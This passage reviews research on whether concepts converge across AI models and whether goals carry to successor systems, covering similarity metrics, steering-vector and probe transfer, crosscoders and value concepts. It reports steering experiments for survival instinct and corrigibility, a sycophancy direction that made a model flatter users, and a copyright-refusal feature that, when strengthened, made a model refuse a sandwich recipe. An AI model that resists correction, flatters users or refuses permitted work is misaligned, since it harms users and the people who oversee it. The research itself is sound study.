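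The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Huh and his co-authors gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on one vision model and one language model and found an overlap of 0.135. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but it means the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours.

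### Why larger networks look more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in each representation. If a very wide network's activity is random, its representations of different inputs are all about equally dissimilar. Two such networks therefore produce nearly the same table of similarities. For pure noise of width *d* and *n* inputs, the expected CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real networks have lower chance scores because their activity varies in fewer independent directions. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbours is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width.

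The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be higher by chance, just as the highest of ten dice rolls averages about 5.8, compared with 3.5 for a single roll.

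To correct for both causes, Gröger and colleagues use a permutation test:

1. Calculate the highest score *s* over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

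A corrected score can fall while the raw score rises. Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3, and a pair of large networks scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.20.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but barely changed the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both measures. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances found no similarity above chance for most pairs. The models therefore placed some of the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

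Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with identical layouts must also have identical local neighbourhoods.

This conclusion may depend on how the test treats layers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the threshold depends on whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, even if the best real match is between other layers. Correction changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared only middle layers or only final layers, correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families.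 They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

The evidence that neighbour overlap grows is also weaker than it appears. The 2024 study clipped extreme values before comparing representations. Shi and colleagues found that in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when extreme values were clipped, but fell when they were not. Similarity above chance is well established, but the claim that it grows as models improve depends on choices of method that researchers have not agreed on.

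### Which inputs are related, and how closely

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that switching from CKA to mutual nearest neighbours changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are related. To separate the two differences, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

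They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks' trees share. In the example of six stones, each tree has five links. The three links between stones of the same material appear in both trees, but the two between stones of different materials do not, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

They then made both the local and the global measure sensitive to distance. Each shared link counts for exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂|/τ), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. This τ sets how strict the comparison is and is unrelated to the threshold above. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for almost nothing when τ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original score remained, averaged over the same 204 pairs of models.

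| τ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter comparison penalises every mismatch more, which explains some of this fall. But the link between a language model's size and its score also weakened, which the harsher penalty alone would not cause. Between the loosest and strictest settings, their average rank correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.29 for neighbours and from 0.65 to 0.13 for spanning trees.

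When You and colleagues ignored distances, all 204 pairs were more similar than chance by both measures, and both scores generally rose with size. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

This revises Gröger's conclusion only in part. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two networks with the same nearest neighbours automatically share many links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, as all three do in the example of six stones. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but it is unresolved whether this overlap grows with model size. The finding that distances match poorly doesn't have the problem of automatically shared links, and it supports what Gröger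 and colleagues had already found for close neighbours.

Two networks can have the same concepts even when their distances don't match. Shi and colleagues studied a simplified model in which two networks learn the same relation between inputs with different training objectives. Given enough data, the networks almost always put the distances in the same order, but the distances never came to match. Comparing only the sizes of the distances, and not their order, would wrongly suggest that the networks had learned different things.

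### Coarse categories and fine distinctions

With only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. A picture of a car might have other cars as its neighbours simply because the set contains few cars. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a different car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The two models would then disagree even though both neighbours are sensible.

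Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 million pictures. The overlap between the vision model and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when the set is larger, so the scores for the smaller and larger sets measure similarity at different levels of detail. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap remained stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to group things in broadly the same way but differ on finer distinctions.

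Better descriptions did not remove the difference between vision and language models. When an AI model wrote captions for pictures in a thousand categories, the similarity between the two kinds of model stopped increasing once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. The difference also extended beyond fine detail. Within single categories, the two kinds of model ordered distances 77–85% as consistently as two vision models did, compared with 51–58% over all the pictures.

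The trend reported in 2024 also did not continue in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with the expected increase in overlap with vision models.

Most successors will resemble their predecessors more than a language model resembles a vision model. Six language models from different families ordered the captions within each category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that successive language models trained on similar text will share fairly fine distinctions as well as broad categories.

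### From shared neighbours to shared goals

None of these studies compared goals, so any conclusion about goals is an inference. A goal usually depends on where a category ends, which similarity between representations does not determine. Suppose the proportion of four-bonded carbon falls from 100% to 10% in equal steps across ten carbon films, and two systems represent the films in the same order and at the same distances, so that they score 1 on every measure described above. The predecessor counts a film as diamond if at least 80% of its carbon is four-bonded, while the successor requires only 40%. They disagree about four of the ten films, so even with complete Platonic convergence, the successor may fill a warehouse with films that its predecessor would have rejected.

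Shared neighbours can help if developers supply the category boundary themselves. Suppose they label a large set of stones and classify each new stone by a majority vote of its ten nearest neighbours. If two networks share all ten neighbours, they must classify the new stone the same way. If they share only one or two, their classifications will still match when all the neighbours in both networks have the same label. They are most likely to differ near the edge of a category, where the neighbours have different labels.

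Similarity scores, like distances between reward functions, depend on the inputs that researchers choose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. Developers who want to know whether a goal has been preserved would therefore learn more from pictures of a few hundred stones near the edge of the old category than from a thousand ordinary pictures.

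### The world or the training data?

Networks might converge because of the structure of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis implies, or because they learn from similar data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. Under this reading, models with different observations could form different concepts.

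According to the philosophical case for limits on universality, models may learn similar concepts partly because people produce their training data. Most cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Photographs of cars and sentences about cars both come from people's experience with cars, so a vision model and a language model could learn similar concepts of a car even if other intelligent beings would use different concepts. The networks also learn by similar methods, which may favour similar solutions. On this view, today's models are converging on a human-scale description of the world, and a system that learned only from simulations of quantum physics or galaxies might arrive at a different one.

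One reply is that developers can add satellite images, medical scans and protein structures until the data cover almost everything. Critics answer that people also designed the instruments that collect these data, guided by their own theories about what was worth measuring. But this seems to show only that human choices limit which parts of the world a model learns about, not that what it learns there is a human invention. People decided to build a particle collider and chose its energy, for example, but they couldn't choose what the collisions would produce.

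A second argument, from physics, is that a successor that works at a new scale may need concepts that its predecessor lacked. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the theories do not always join smoothly. For instance, ray optics treats light as straight lines and predicts infinite brightness where many rays meet, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Wave optics instead predicts fine fringes there, and physicists need further concepts to describe them. The old concepts can remain useful at their own scale, and engineers still design lenses with rays.

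Critics also argue that even thermodynamics depends on the observer. To calculate the entropy of a gas, a physicist divides its possible states into cells and counts them, and classical physics doesn't determine how large the cells should be. This objection is weak against temperature, the standard example of a natural abstraction, because temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy. Changing the size of all the cells adds a constant to the entropy, which leaves the temperature unchanged.

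Experiments so far cannot separate the two explanations, because nearly all the models learned from data that people had selected. Some results hint that the type of data matters. Koepke and colleagues mention earlier work in which models trained only on three-dimensional shapes were less similar to language models unless researchers carefully selected which part of the representation to compare. They also found that better language models were no closer to an audio model, though short captions may explain this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, the kind an agent would use to pursue a goal.

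Whether convergence comes from the world or from shared data may not matter for a successor trained on much the same human data as its predecessor, since both explanations predict similar concepts. It matters a great deal for a successor with different experience. Suppose the diamond maker's predecessor learned from photographs and text, and its successor learns mainly from pressure and electrical sensors in its own furnaces. If convergence comes from the world, the successor should still develop something close to the old concept of diamond, provided its sensors can distinguish diamond from other materials, but there is much less reason to expect this if convergence comes from shared data. Developers also couldn't compare the two systems by giving them the same inputs. They would need to photograph the stones that the successor's sensors had measured and match each photograph to its measurements,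 and the comparison would cover only stones that both systems could observe.

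## Can a concept found in one trained model be located and used in another?

Similarity scores measure whether two networks arrange the same inputs similarly, but not whether a concept affects what both networks do. To test this more directly, researchers can find a concept in one model, locate its match in the other, and change it to see how the second model's behavior changes. They can do this because networks often represent a concept as a *direction*, a list of numbers that can be added to the network's internal activity. For example, adding a direction for chess makes a language model more likely to write about chess. A direction used this way is called a *steering vector*.

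Most experiments that carry a direction from model A to model B follow these steps:

1. Give both models the same inputs and record their internal activity.
2. Fit a map that converts A's activity into B's as accurately as possible.
3. Apply the map to A's direction for the concept.
4. Add the result to B's activity, and check whether B's output changes as A's did.

The map can be restricted to a rotation, or it can be any linear map, which may also stretch and skew the space. Suppose A represents graphite as (1, 0) and glass as (0, 1), while B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn converts both. If A's direction for diamond is (2, 1), the same turn predicts that B's is (−1, 2), although nobody used diamond to find the turn. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can work well only if the concepts are related to each other in much the same way in both models. Adding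 a large vector in any direction to a model's activations changes its output somehow, so researchers also test random directions and maps fitted to mismatched pairs as controls.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Atlas-Alignment* to avoid interpreting every new model from scratch. They started with about 16,000 labelled features in a small Gemma model and fitted maps to other language models, using 500,000 passages of text. For 454 features in one layer of a Llama model, a rotation nearly always ranked the correct feature first. Ordinary linear regression almost always failed, so a transfer may fail because of the map even if the second model has the concept.

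In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models by matching the vectors each uses to score the same 100,000 pieces of text as possible next outputs. This didn't require running any text through the models. They used the map to transfer steering vectors from small Llama models to a larger one, for behaviours including corrigibility (accepting correction) and survival instinct. This resembles a transfer from a model to its successor, but the models came from one family and probably shared much of their training data.

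### Which internal changes lead to a word?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) asked whether the internal changes that make a model produce a given word match across model families. They used the Jacobian lens, which other researchers use to read concepts out of a network.

Let *h* be the activity at some layer, and let *u* be the output vector for "diamond". Apart from some rescaling, the network scores the word by taking the dot product of *u* and the network's final activity. A matrix *J*, averaged over many texts, approximates how a small change in *h* alters the final activity. A small change δ in *h* therefore changes the score by about *v* · δ, where *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*, so moving *h* in the direction *v* raises the score fastest. The lens gives such a direction for every word in the vocabulary, without requiring examples of the concept.

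Murphy and Brostow compared the directions for 1,456 English words in 23 language models from five families. They used a version of CKA, a similarity measure, that averages 0 for unrelated networks. Between models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 late in the network. The output vectors alone scored 0.64, and keeping them but replacing the trained layers with random ones gave 0.57, so the later layers' agreement goes beyond what the models share in their output vocabulary. Removing statistics about which words occur together lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72.

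The problems Gröger and colleagues found in earlier similarity scores are less serious in this study, which compared layers at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best match. Shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002. The scores rose with model size mainly up to about a billion parameters.

The researchers then tested whether the directions work in other models. They fitted rotations on 6,000 words and used them to carry the directions for 300 other words between 17 of the models. Halfway through the network, a carried direction made the intended word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own direction.

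Steering towards one word also changes the probability of others. A push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured these side effects on 2,499 other words, and compared those of a carried direction with those of the receiving model's own. When a rotation carried the direction, the rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78. The paper's statement that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering of an unrestricted linear map is based on the ratio of these correlations, so it doesn't mean that a carried direction is 92% as strong as the receiving model's own.

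When each model used its own direction for the same word, the side effects in different model families correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. A carried direction therefore acts much like the receiver's own, even when the two models associate different things with the word. For instance, pushing a predecessor towards "diamond" with its own direction might also raise "carbon", while doing the same in its successor might raise "jewellery". If developers used the predecessor's direction in the successor, it would probably raise "jewellery" as well.

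### From text to images

A language model's directions can also change what a vision model reports. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only Llama model and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to the activity for a photo of a dog, the model answered "elephant". They also placed two dog photos side by side and changed the activity for only one half. Across various object pairs, the model named the new object in only that half 92% of the time. The change therefore acted as information about one part of the picture rather than as an instruction to say a word.

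The next table compares directions mapped from another model by a rotation with directions found in the receiving model itself. SDXL generates pictures from text. The image classifiers were trained to sort photos into 1,000 numbered classes, without any text.

| Transfer | Measure | Carried direction | Receiver's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models to Qwen3-VL | Names the new object | 87% | 99% |
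| Language models to SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| Language models to image classifiers | Rise in the target's log-odds | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| Image classifiers to language models | Rise in the target's log-odds | 3.1 | 15.7 |

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain why they match language models. The image classifiers did not, yet all 437 pairings of a classifier and a language model showed some transfer each way. The transferred directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the rise in the classifiers went to classes closely related to the target, so much of what transferred was a general category. Koepke and colleagues similarly found that vision and language models agree more on broad groups than on fine distinctions. People chose the 1,000 classes, so the result doesn't rule out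 a human influence on the concepts.

The lens works backwards from a model's outputs, so a successor that learned mainly from its own sensors might not have anything to compare in this way. When Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to image networks that had learned without labels, the networks' directions matched those of language models less well than when the networks' layers were random. The networks' activity did resemble that of language models, so similar activity doesn't guarantee that the same directions will work. A video network that had also learned without labels did match other video models, but through a more elaborate classifier.

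The tests between language models used ordinary vocabulary. The similarity comparison covered 1,456 words: 939 nouns, 322 verbs, 145 adjectives and 50 adverbs. A sample of common words that large must include abstract ones and probably some evaluative ones, but Murphy and Brostow give no separate results for either. The image tests used objects, and the video tests used physical actions. In the study's only test of broader traits, they transferred directions for seven character traits between four chat models, using rotations fitted to the models' activity for individual words. Every trait they could test shifted as intended, and the transferred directions had, on average, 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

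None of these tests checked which borderline cases a concept covers. Two models with matching directions for "diamond" could still differ in which of the carbon films from the earlier example they classify as diamond.

### Detecting a concept and acting on it

Researchers can also use a direction as the weights of a linear probe, which gives a high score when a concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had reason to expect that the best direction for detecting a concept would differ from the best one for steering, and they tested this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

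Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, and texts about diamond raise both by 1 on average. The first number varies a lot between texts for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 4, while the second has a variance of only 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best probe weights each number by its average rise divided by its variance. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/0.25, a ratio of 1 to 16, so the probe relies mostly on the second number. Steering the model by adding those weights to its activity would change almost nothing except the second number. If later layers rely on the first, the output will hardly change, even though the probe detects diamond well.

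Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ.

Δμ is the difference between the average activity with and without the concept, Σ describes how the activity varies within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to detection, which approaches the direction of Δμ as λ grows. In the example, setting λ to the average variance of 2.125 reduces the ratio of the weights from 16 to about 2.6.

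The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models. A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. Detection worked best with λ near the average variance in all six combinations of model and concept. Steering worked best with λ at least ten times higher, which brings the direction closer to the plain difference. With λ at the average variance, the truthfulness direction had only 21–64% of the plain difference's steering effect. The gap was much smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference.

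Steering and probing also need different rules for converting a direction from model A to model B. A steering vector is a change in activity, so the map from A to B applies to it directly. A's probe takes A's activity as input, so using it on B requires first mapping B's activity to A. If this reverse map is *M* and A's probe is *w*, the score for activity *h* in B is *w* · *Mh*, so the probe for B is *M*ᵀ*w*.

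Sadeghi and Becker fitted both maps on neutral text, without examples of the concepts. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiver's own probes. For example, if the receiver's own probe ranks a true answer above a false one 97% of the time, a carried probe that keeps 85% of that advantage over chance does so 90% of the time. The carried plain difference had 44–93% of the steering effect of the receiver's own plain difference. In 11 of 12 cases, it kept a smaller share than the probe did.

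This difference is a tendency, not a firm result, because nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers set in advance. A loss is also hard to detect when probes are nearly perfect. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65–79% of their performance and did better than steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may have caused some of the loss in steering.

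The better transfer of probes partly helps with translating a goal. To score a successor's plans with the old utility function, a developer only needs to detect whether the successor predicts that a plan will result in diamond. Finding out whether diamond is one of the successor's own goals takes more than a probe. Suppose the successor's world model distinguishes diamond from silicon carbide, but the successor chooses plans only for hardness and clarity. A transferred probe could detect diamond perfectly even though the distinction doesn't affect the successor's choices. The developer would have to change the successor's representation of diamond, keep those of hardness and clarity fixed, and see whether it chooses a different plan.

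### Concepts without a counterpart

Transferring a direction from one model to another tests one concept at a time, and someone has to choose the concept. Researchers can look for differences that nobody anticipated with a *crosscoder*, a network that describes the activity of two models using one dictionary of features. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B, and only a few features are active on any given text. Training adjusts the features and their directions so that the active features reconstruct the activity of both models as accurately as possible.

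If a feature's direction is long in model A and nearly zero in model B, the feature probably belongs to A alone. If the lengths are 9 and 1, for example, A's share of the total length is 0.9. Crosscoders tend to miss such features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one model's.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Of the roughly 131,000 features in their *dedicated feature crosscoder*, 5% can describe only model A, another 5% only model B, and the two models share the rest. They trained it on 100 million matched pieces of text. Earlier studies used crosscoders only to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, but this one compared models with different architectures.

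In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but strengthening this feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of superiority.

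A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up. The researchers had not known about this difference between the models beforehand. The comparison also found a feature in the DeepSeek model for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. That model is built on a Qwen model, however, so this is weak evidence that the finding extends to other Chinese models.

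Jiralerspong and Bricken checked these features in two ways. First, they trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate each feature from one model to the other, and steered each model with its version of the feature. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. All the main features received the highest score for exclusivity, meaning the translated version had a completely different effect from the original. Second, they steered with each feature at various strengths on 30 prompts. The American exceptionalism feature, for example, had a strong effect in Llama and none in Qwen.

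### How reliable is a list of exclusive features?

The researchers could count errors only on artificial data, where they knew the right answers. They generated activity for two imaginary models from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The dedicated crosscoder found more of these 102 than a standard one, especially when its dictionary was too small for all the concepts, as is likely with real models. It also usually had more false positives, meaning features reserved for one model that matched a shared concept or no concept. The rates of missed concepts and false positives both varied with dictionary size, so they don't provide an error rate for real models.

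The results for real models suggest that false positives are common. The features reserved for Llama and those reserved for Qwen both included some for hacking, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation. Some features with the highest exclusivity score concerned hiking trails and winter weather in Llama, and leap years and software installation in Qwen. Neither model is likely to lack these concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive feature is a separate representation and doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama may use several features for a concept that Qwen represents with one, or may represent it in a way that a linear map can't convert.

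The method also misses some concepts. The researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen three times with different random starting values and found ten political themes among the exclusive features. Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. American exceptionalism, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in two. The other five themes each appeared in only one, so a fourth run would probably find more. The dictionary also accounted for only about 82% of the variation in the models' activity, and a concept could lie in the remaining 18%.

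Despite these errors, such a list could help developers find where translating goals is likely to fail. Suppose they train a dedicated crosscoder on the diamond maker's predecessor and successor. If the shared features can reconstruct the predecessor's direction for diamond, developers have a candidate translation to test. If reconstructing it requires features reserved for the predecessor, a simple map is likely to lose part of the concept, and developers would have to look for a more complicated match or decide what the old term should refer to.

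The features reserved for the successor could matter just as much. If one of them represents diamond made of carbon-13, developers could decide how much to value each isotope before the successor starts separating them.

A goal may not correspond to a single entry in the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken also transferred a direction for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, from Llama to Qwen through the shared features. The closest feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with that direction, so it could account for only about 14% (0.38²) of the direction's squared length. They combined ten features, and the result made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did. For diamond, developers would similarly have to check a group of features, and losing one might matter more than losing the others.

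A shared feature can also hide a difference between the two models' concepts, because it has the same level of activity for both models on any text. Suppose diamond is almost the only hard clear crystal in the training texts. A single shared feature could then stand for diamond in the predecessor and for any hard clear crystal in the successor, and still reconstruct both models' activations almost perfectly. Developers could look for such a difference by including texts about silicon carbide, another hard clear crystal, and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse for one of the models.

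The method may work least well for comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. Developers would most often want to make this comparison, since many successors are built this way. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a known problem that makes it harder to isolate what is specific to one model.

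## Do concepts of value carry over as well as concepts of physical things?

The experiments on carrying concepts between models mostly used ordinary vocabulary. Builders usually want an AI system to care about things like fairness, harm and happiness, but it is less clear whether these concepts carry over to a successor. Three claims are easy to confuse: that two systems both represent a concept such as fairness, that they apply it to the same cases, and that they both pursue it.

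Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to divide a $1,000 bonus between two workers, one of whom packed 600 parcels and the other 400. The predecessor takes fairness to mean equal shares and pays $500 to each. The successor takes it to mean pay in proportion to output, so it pays $600 and $400. Both systems represent fairness, but they agree on which split is fair only when the workers pack the same number of parcels.

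Now suppose the two systems agree about which pay schemes are fair, but the successor's goal is profit, and it uses the concept of fairness only to predict strikes. An unfair scheme would save $2,000 and raise the chance of a strike by 10 percentage points. If a strike costs $50,000, the added risk costs $5,000 on average, so the successor pays fairly. If new robots reduce the cost of a strike to $10,000, the added risk costs only $1,000, and the successor switches to the unfair scheme, even though its concept of fairness is still the same as its predecessor's.

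### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, which takes its name from earlier posts by Demski, concludes that human values are about latent variables in people's own world models, such as "this person is happy". It rejects the view that values are about sense data, because people want others to be happy and not just to look happy. It also rejects the view that they are about complete physical states, because people had values before anyone knew of quantum fields. In the formal version, a person chooses the action *a* that maximises E[*u*(*X*) | *a*], where *X* stands for variables in the person's model, most of which the person never observes.

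People may therefore never find out whether they got what they wanted. Wentworth's example is someone who pays an engraver to put their name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The customer wants the name to be there, but may never know if someone removes the plaque just before launch. An AI system that learned only from the customer's reactions couldn't distinguish this value from a wish to believe that the name is there.

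A latent variable in a person's world model seems to that person to refer to something real. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the variable corresponds to in the world or in another model. "Tree" probably corresponds to something, since examining one tree reveals something about others, and a system with very different concepts could notice this pattern too. The happiness of ghosts probably doesn't correspond to anything. An AI system helping someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts could use that person's model, which predicts badly, or its own, in which the value may have no meaning.

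A person could perhaps give up caring about ghosts without much loss. In the LessWrong discussion of the problem, one participant described a harder case, a person who justifies almost every value by the happiness of their ancestors. On learning that the ancestors no longer exist, this person might:

- abandon every value that rested on the ancestors;
- keep the same values without that justification;
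- keep them for the sake of a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy;
- keep most of them, but revise those that ancestor worship had distorted.

For example, suppose the person looks after elderly relatives and refuses to sell a field, both to please the ancestors. With the first response, the person gives up both commitments. With the second, they keep both, and with the last, they might keep caring for the relatives but sell the field. An AI system that chose a response for the person would be choosing their values. Demski argues that the right response depends on the person's own preferences, so designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching models.

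Another participant thought an AI system could simply learn people's concepts, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. People can want more tables even if tables aren't a basic part of physics. The reply was that this is right, but that many researchers had wanted AI systems to use their own, better concepts instead. The system would also have to predict which adjustments people would endorse, and the ancestor worshipper may not know which ones to endorse.

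A review of Wentworth's essay compares the problem to de Blanc's and suggests including the translation from the start. The agent keeps one permanent ontology, which contains everything its goal refers to but doesn't specify much of how the world behaves. Every hypothesis the agent can consider comes with a map ι from that hypothesis's states to states of the permanent ontology, so a state *s* has the value *r*(ι(*s*)), where *r* is the original reward function. The agent can then change its mind about physics without having to search for a new map. However, someone has to write an ontology loose enough to fit whatever the agent discovers. Two hypotheses that predict the same observations could also have different maps, as with the sealed boxes, and the review doesn't settle how to handle this ambiguity.

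### Trees and happiness

Yudkowsky expects a strong AI system's concepts to be so unlike human ones that most human concepts would not readily translate into them. Wentworth expects most human concepts to be translatable, and gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

Wentworth has put the probability that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions at 85% or more. Liberty could be such an input, even though people disagree about how much security to give up for it. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, and sees the large differences between cultures as the main reason for doubt. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, but accepts that the human versions may be specific to an environment made up mainly of human minds.

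Others hold that "tree" is a natural abstraction but "happiness" and "morality" are not. Their best argument is that many sets of values fit the same world equally well. Two observers can learn the same facts about a forest and predict its growth equally well, even if one wants to preserve it and the other wants to cut it for timber. The need to predict accurately pushes them towards the same concept of a tree, but gives them no reason to agree on what a tree is worth. Happiness is partly a fact about a person's mind and partly a judgement about which states of mind count. People can use intuition to decide whether drug-induced bliss is happiness, and a successor without the same intuitions might decide differently.

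One reply is that people's values are also facts about people. An alien civilisation would probably have the concept of a sphere, but would have no reason to think of the exact shape of a human body until it met humans. It would then need a compact way to represent that shape. Similarly, a system that deals with people has to predict what they will praise, buy and protest against, so it will probably represent what they value. This seems right, and it applies to any successor trained on human text. But human minds are messy, so there may be several valid accounts of what a person values, and several ways to combine the values of many people.

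Another reply is that natural abstractions might supply a set of possible norms, even if they don't determine which to choose. How much this helps depends on how specific the norms are. Suppose every system divides the world into good and bad states, and can either leave a state as it is or swap it for the other kind. All of them will leave good states alone and swap bad ones. But if two systems disagree completely about which physical states are good, they will act in opposite ways, and sharing the abstract concept "good" doesn't help.

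The menu of possible concepts would be more useful if it were short. One defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis expects abstractions to be roughly discrete. On this view, a mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but no natural concept is only slightly different from it. If fairness works the same way, its boundary might have only a few natural positions, such as equal shares and shares in proportion to output, and developers could test which one a successor uses. But chimpanzees meet some reasonable definitions of a person and not others, which suggests that some value concepts are less discrete.

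### Convergence without natural concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, offers a weaker explanation for shared concepts. It proposes that minds form the same concepts when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, though the result also depends on how the minds are built. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look quite different. Aliens would probably share arithmetic and approximate objects with humans, but would be more likely to share concepts such as money and promises if they studied human data.

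Such agreement can be fragile. Image classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers when shown the same picture at several resolutions. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For instance, the changes that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The earlier classifiers had labeled natural images as people do without having quite the same concepts.

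The essay applies this to goodness. Some people believe Claude Opus 3, an earlier Anthropic model, learned a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If it did, handing decisions over to such systems looks safer. If its concept converged with the human one only under particular conditions, the two could agree in nearly every familiar case but diverge once a powerful system optimises for the concept. The essay leaves open which is true.

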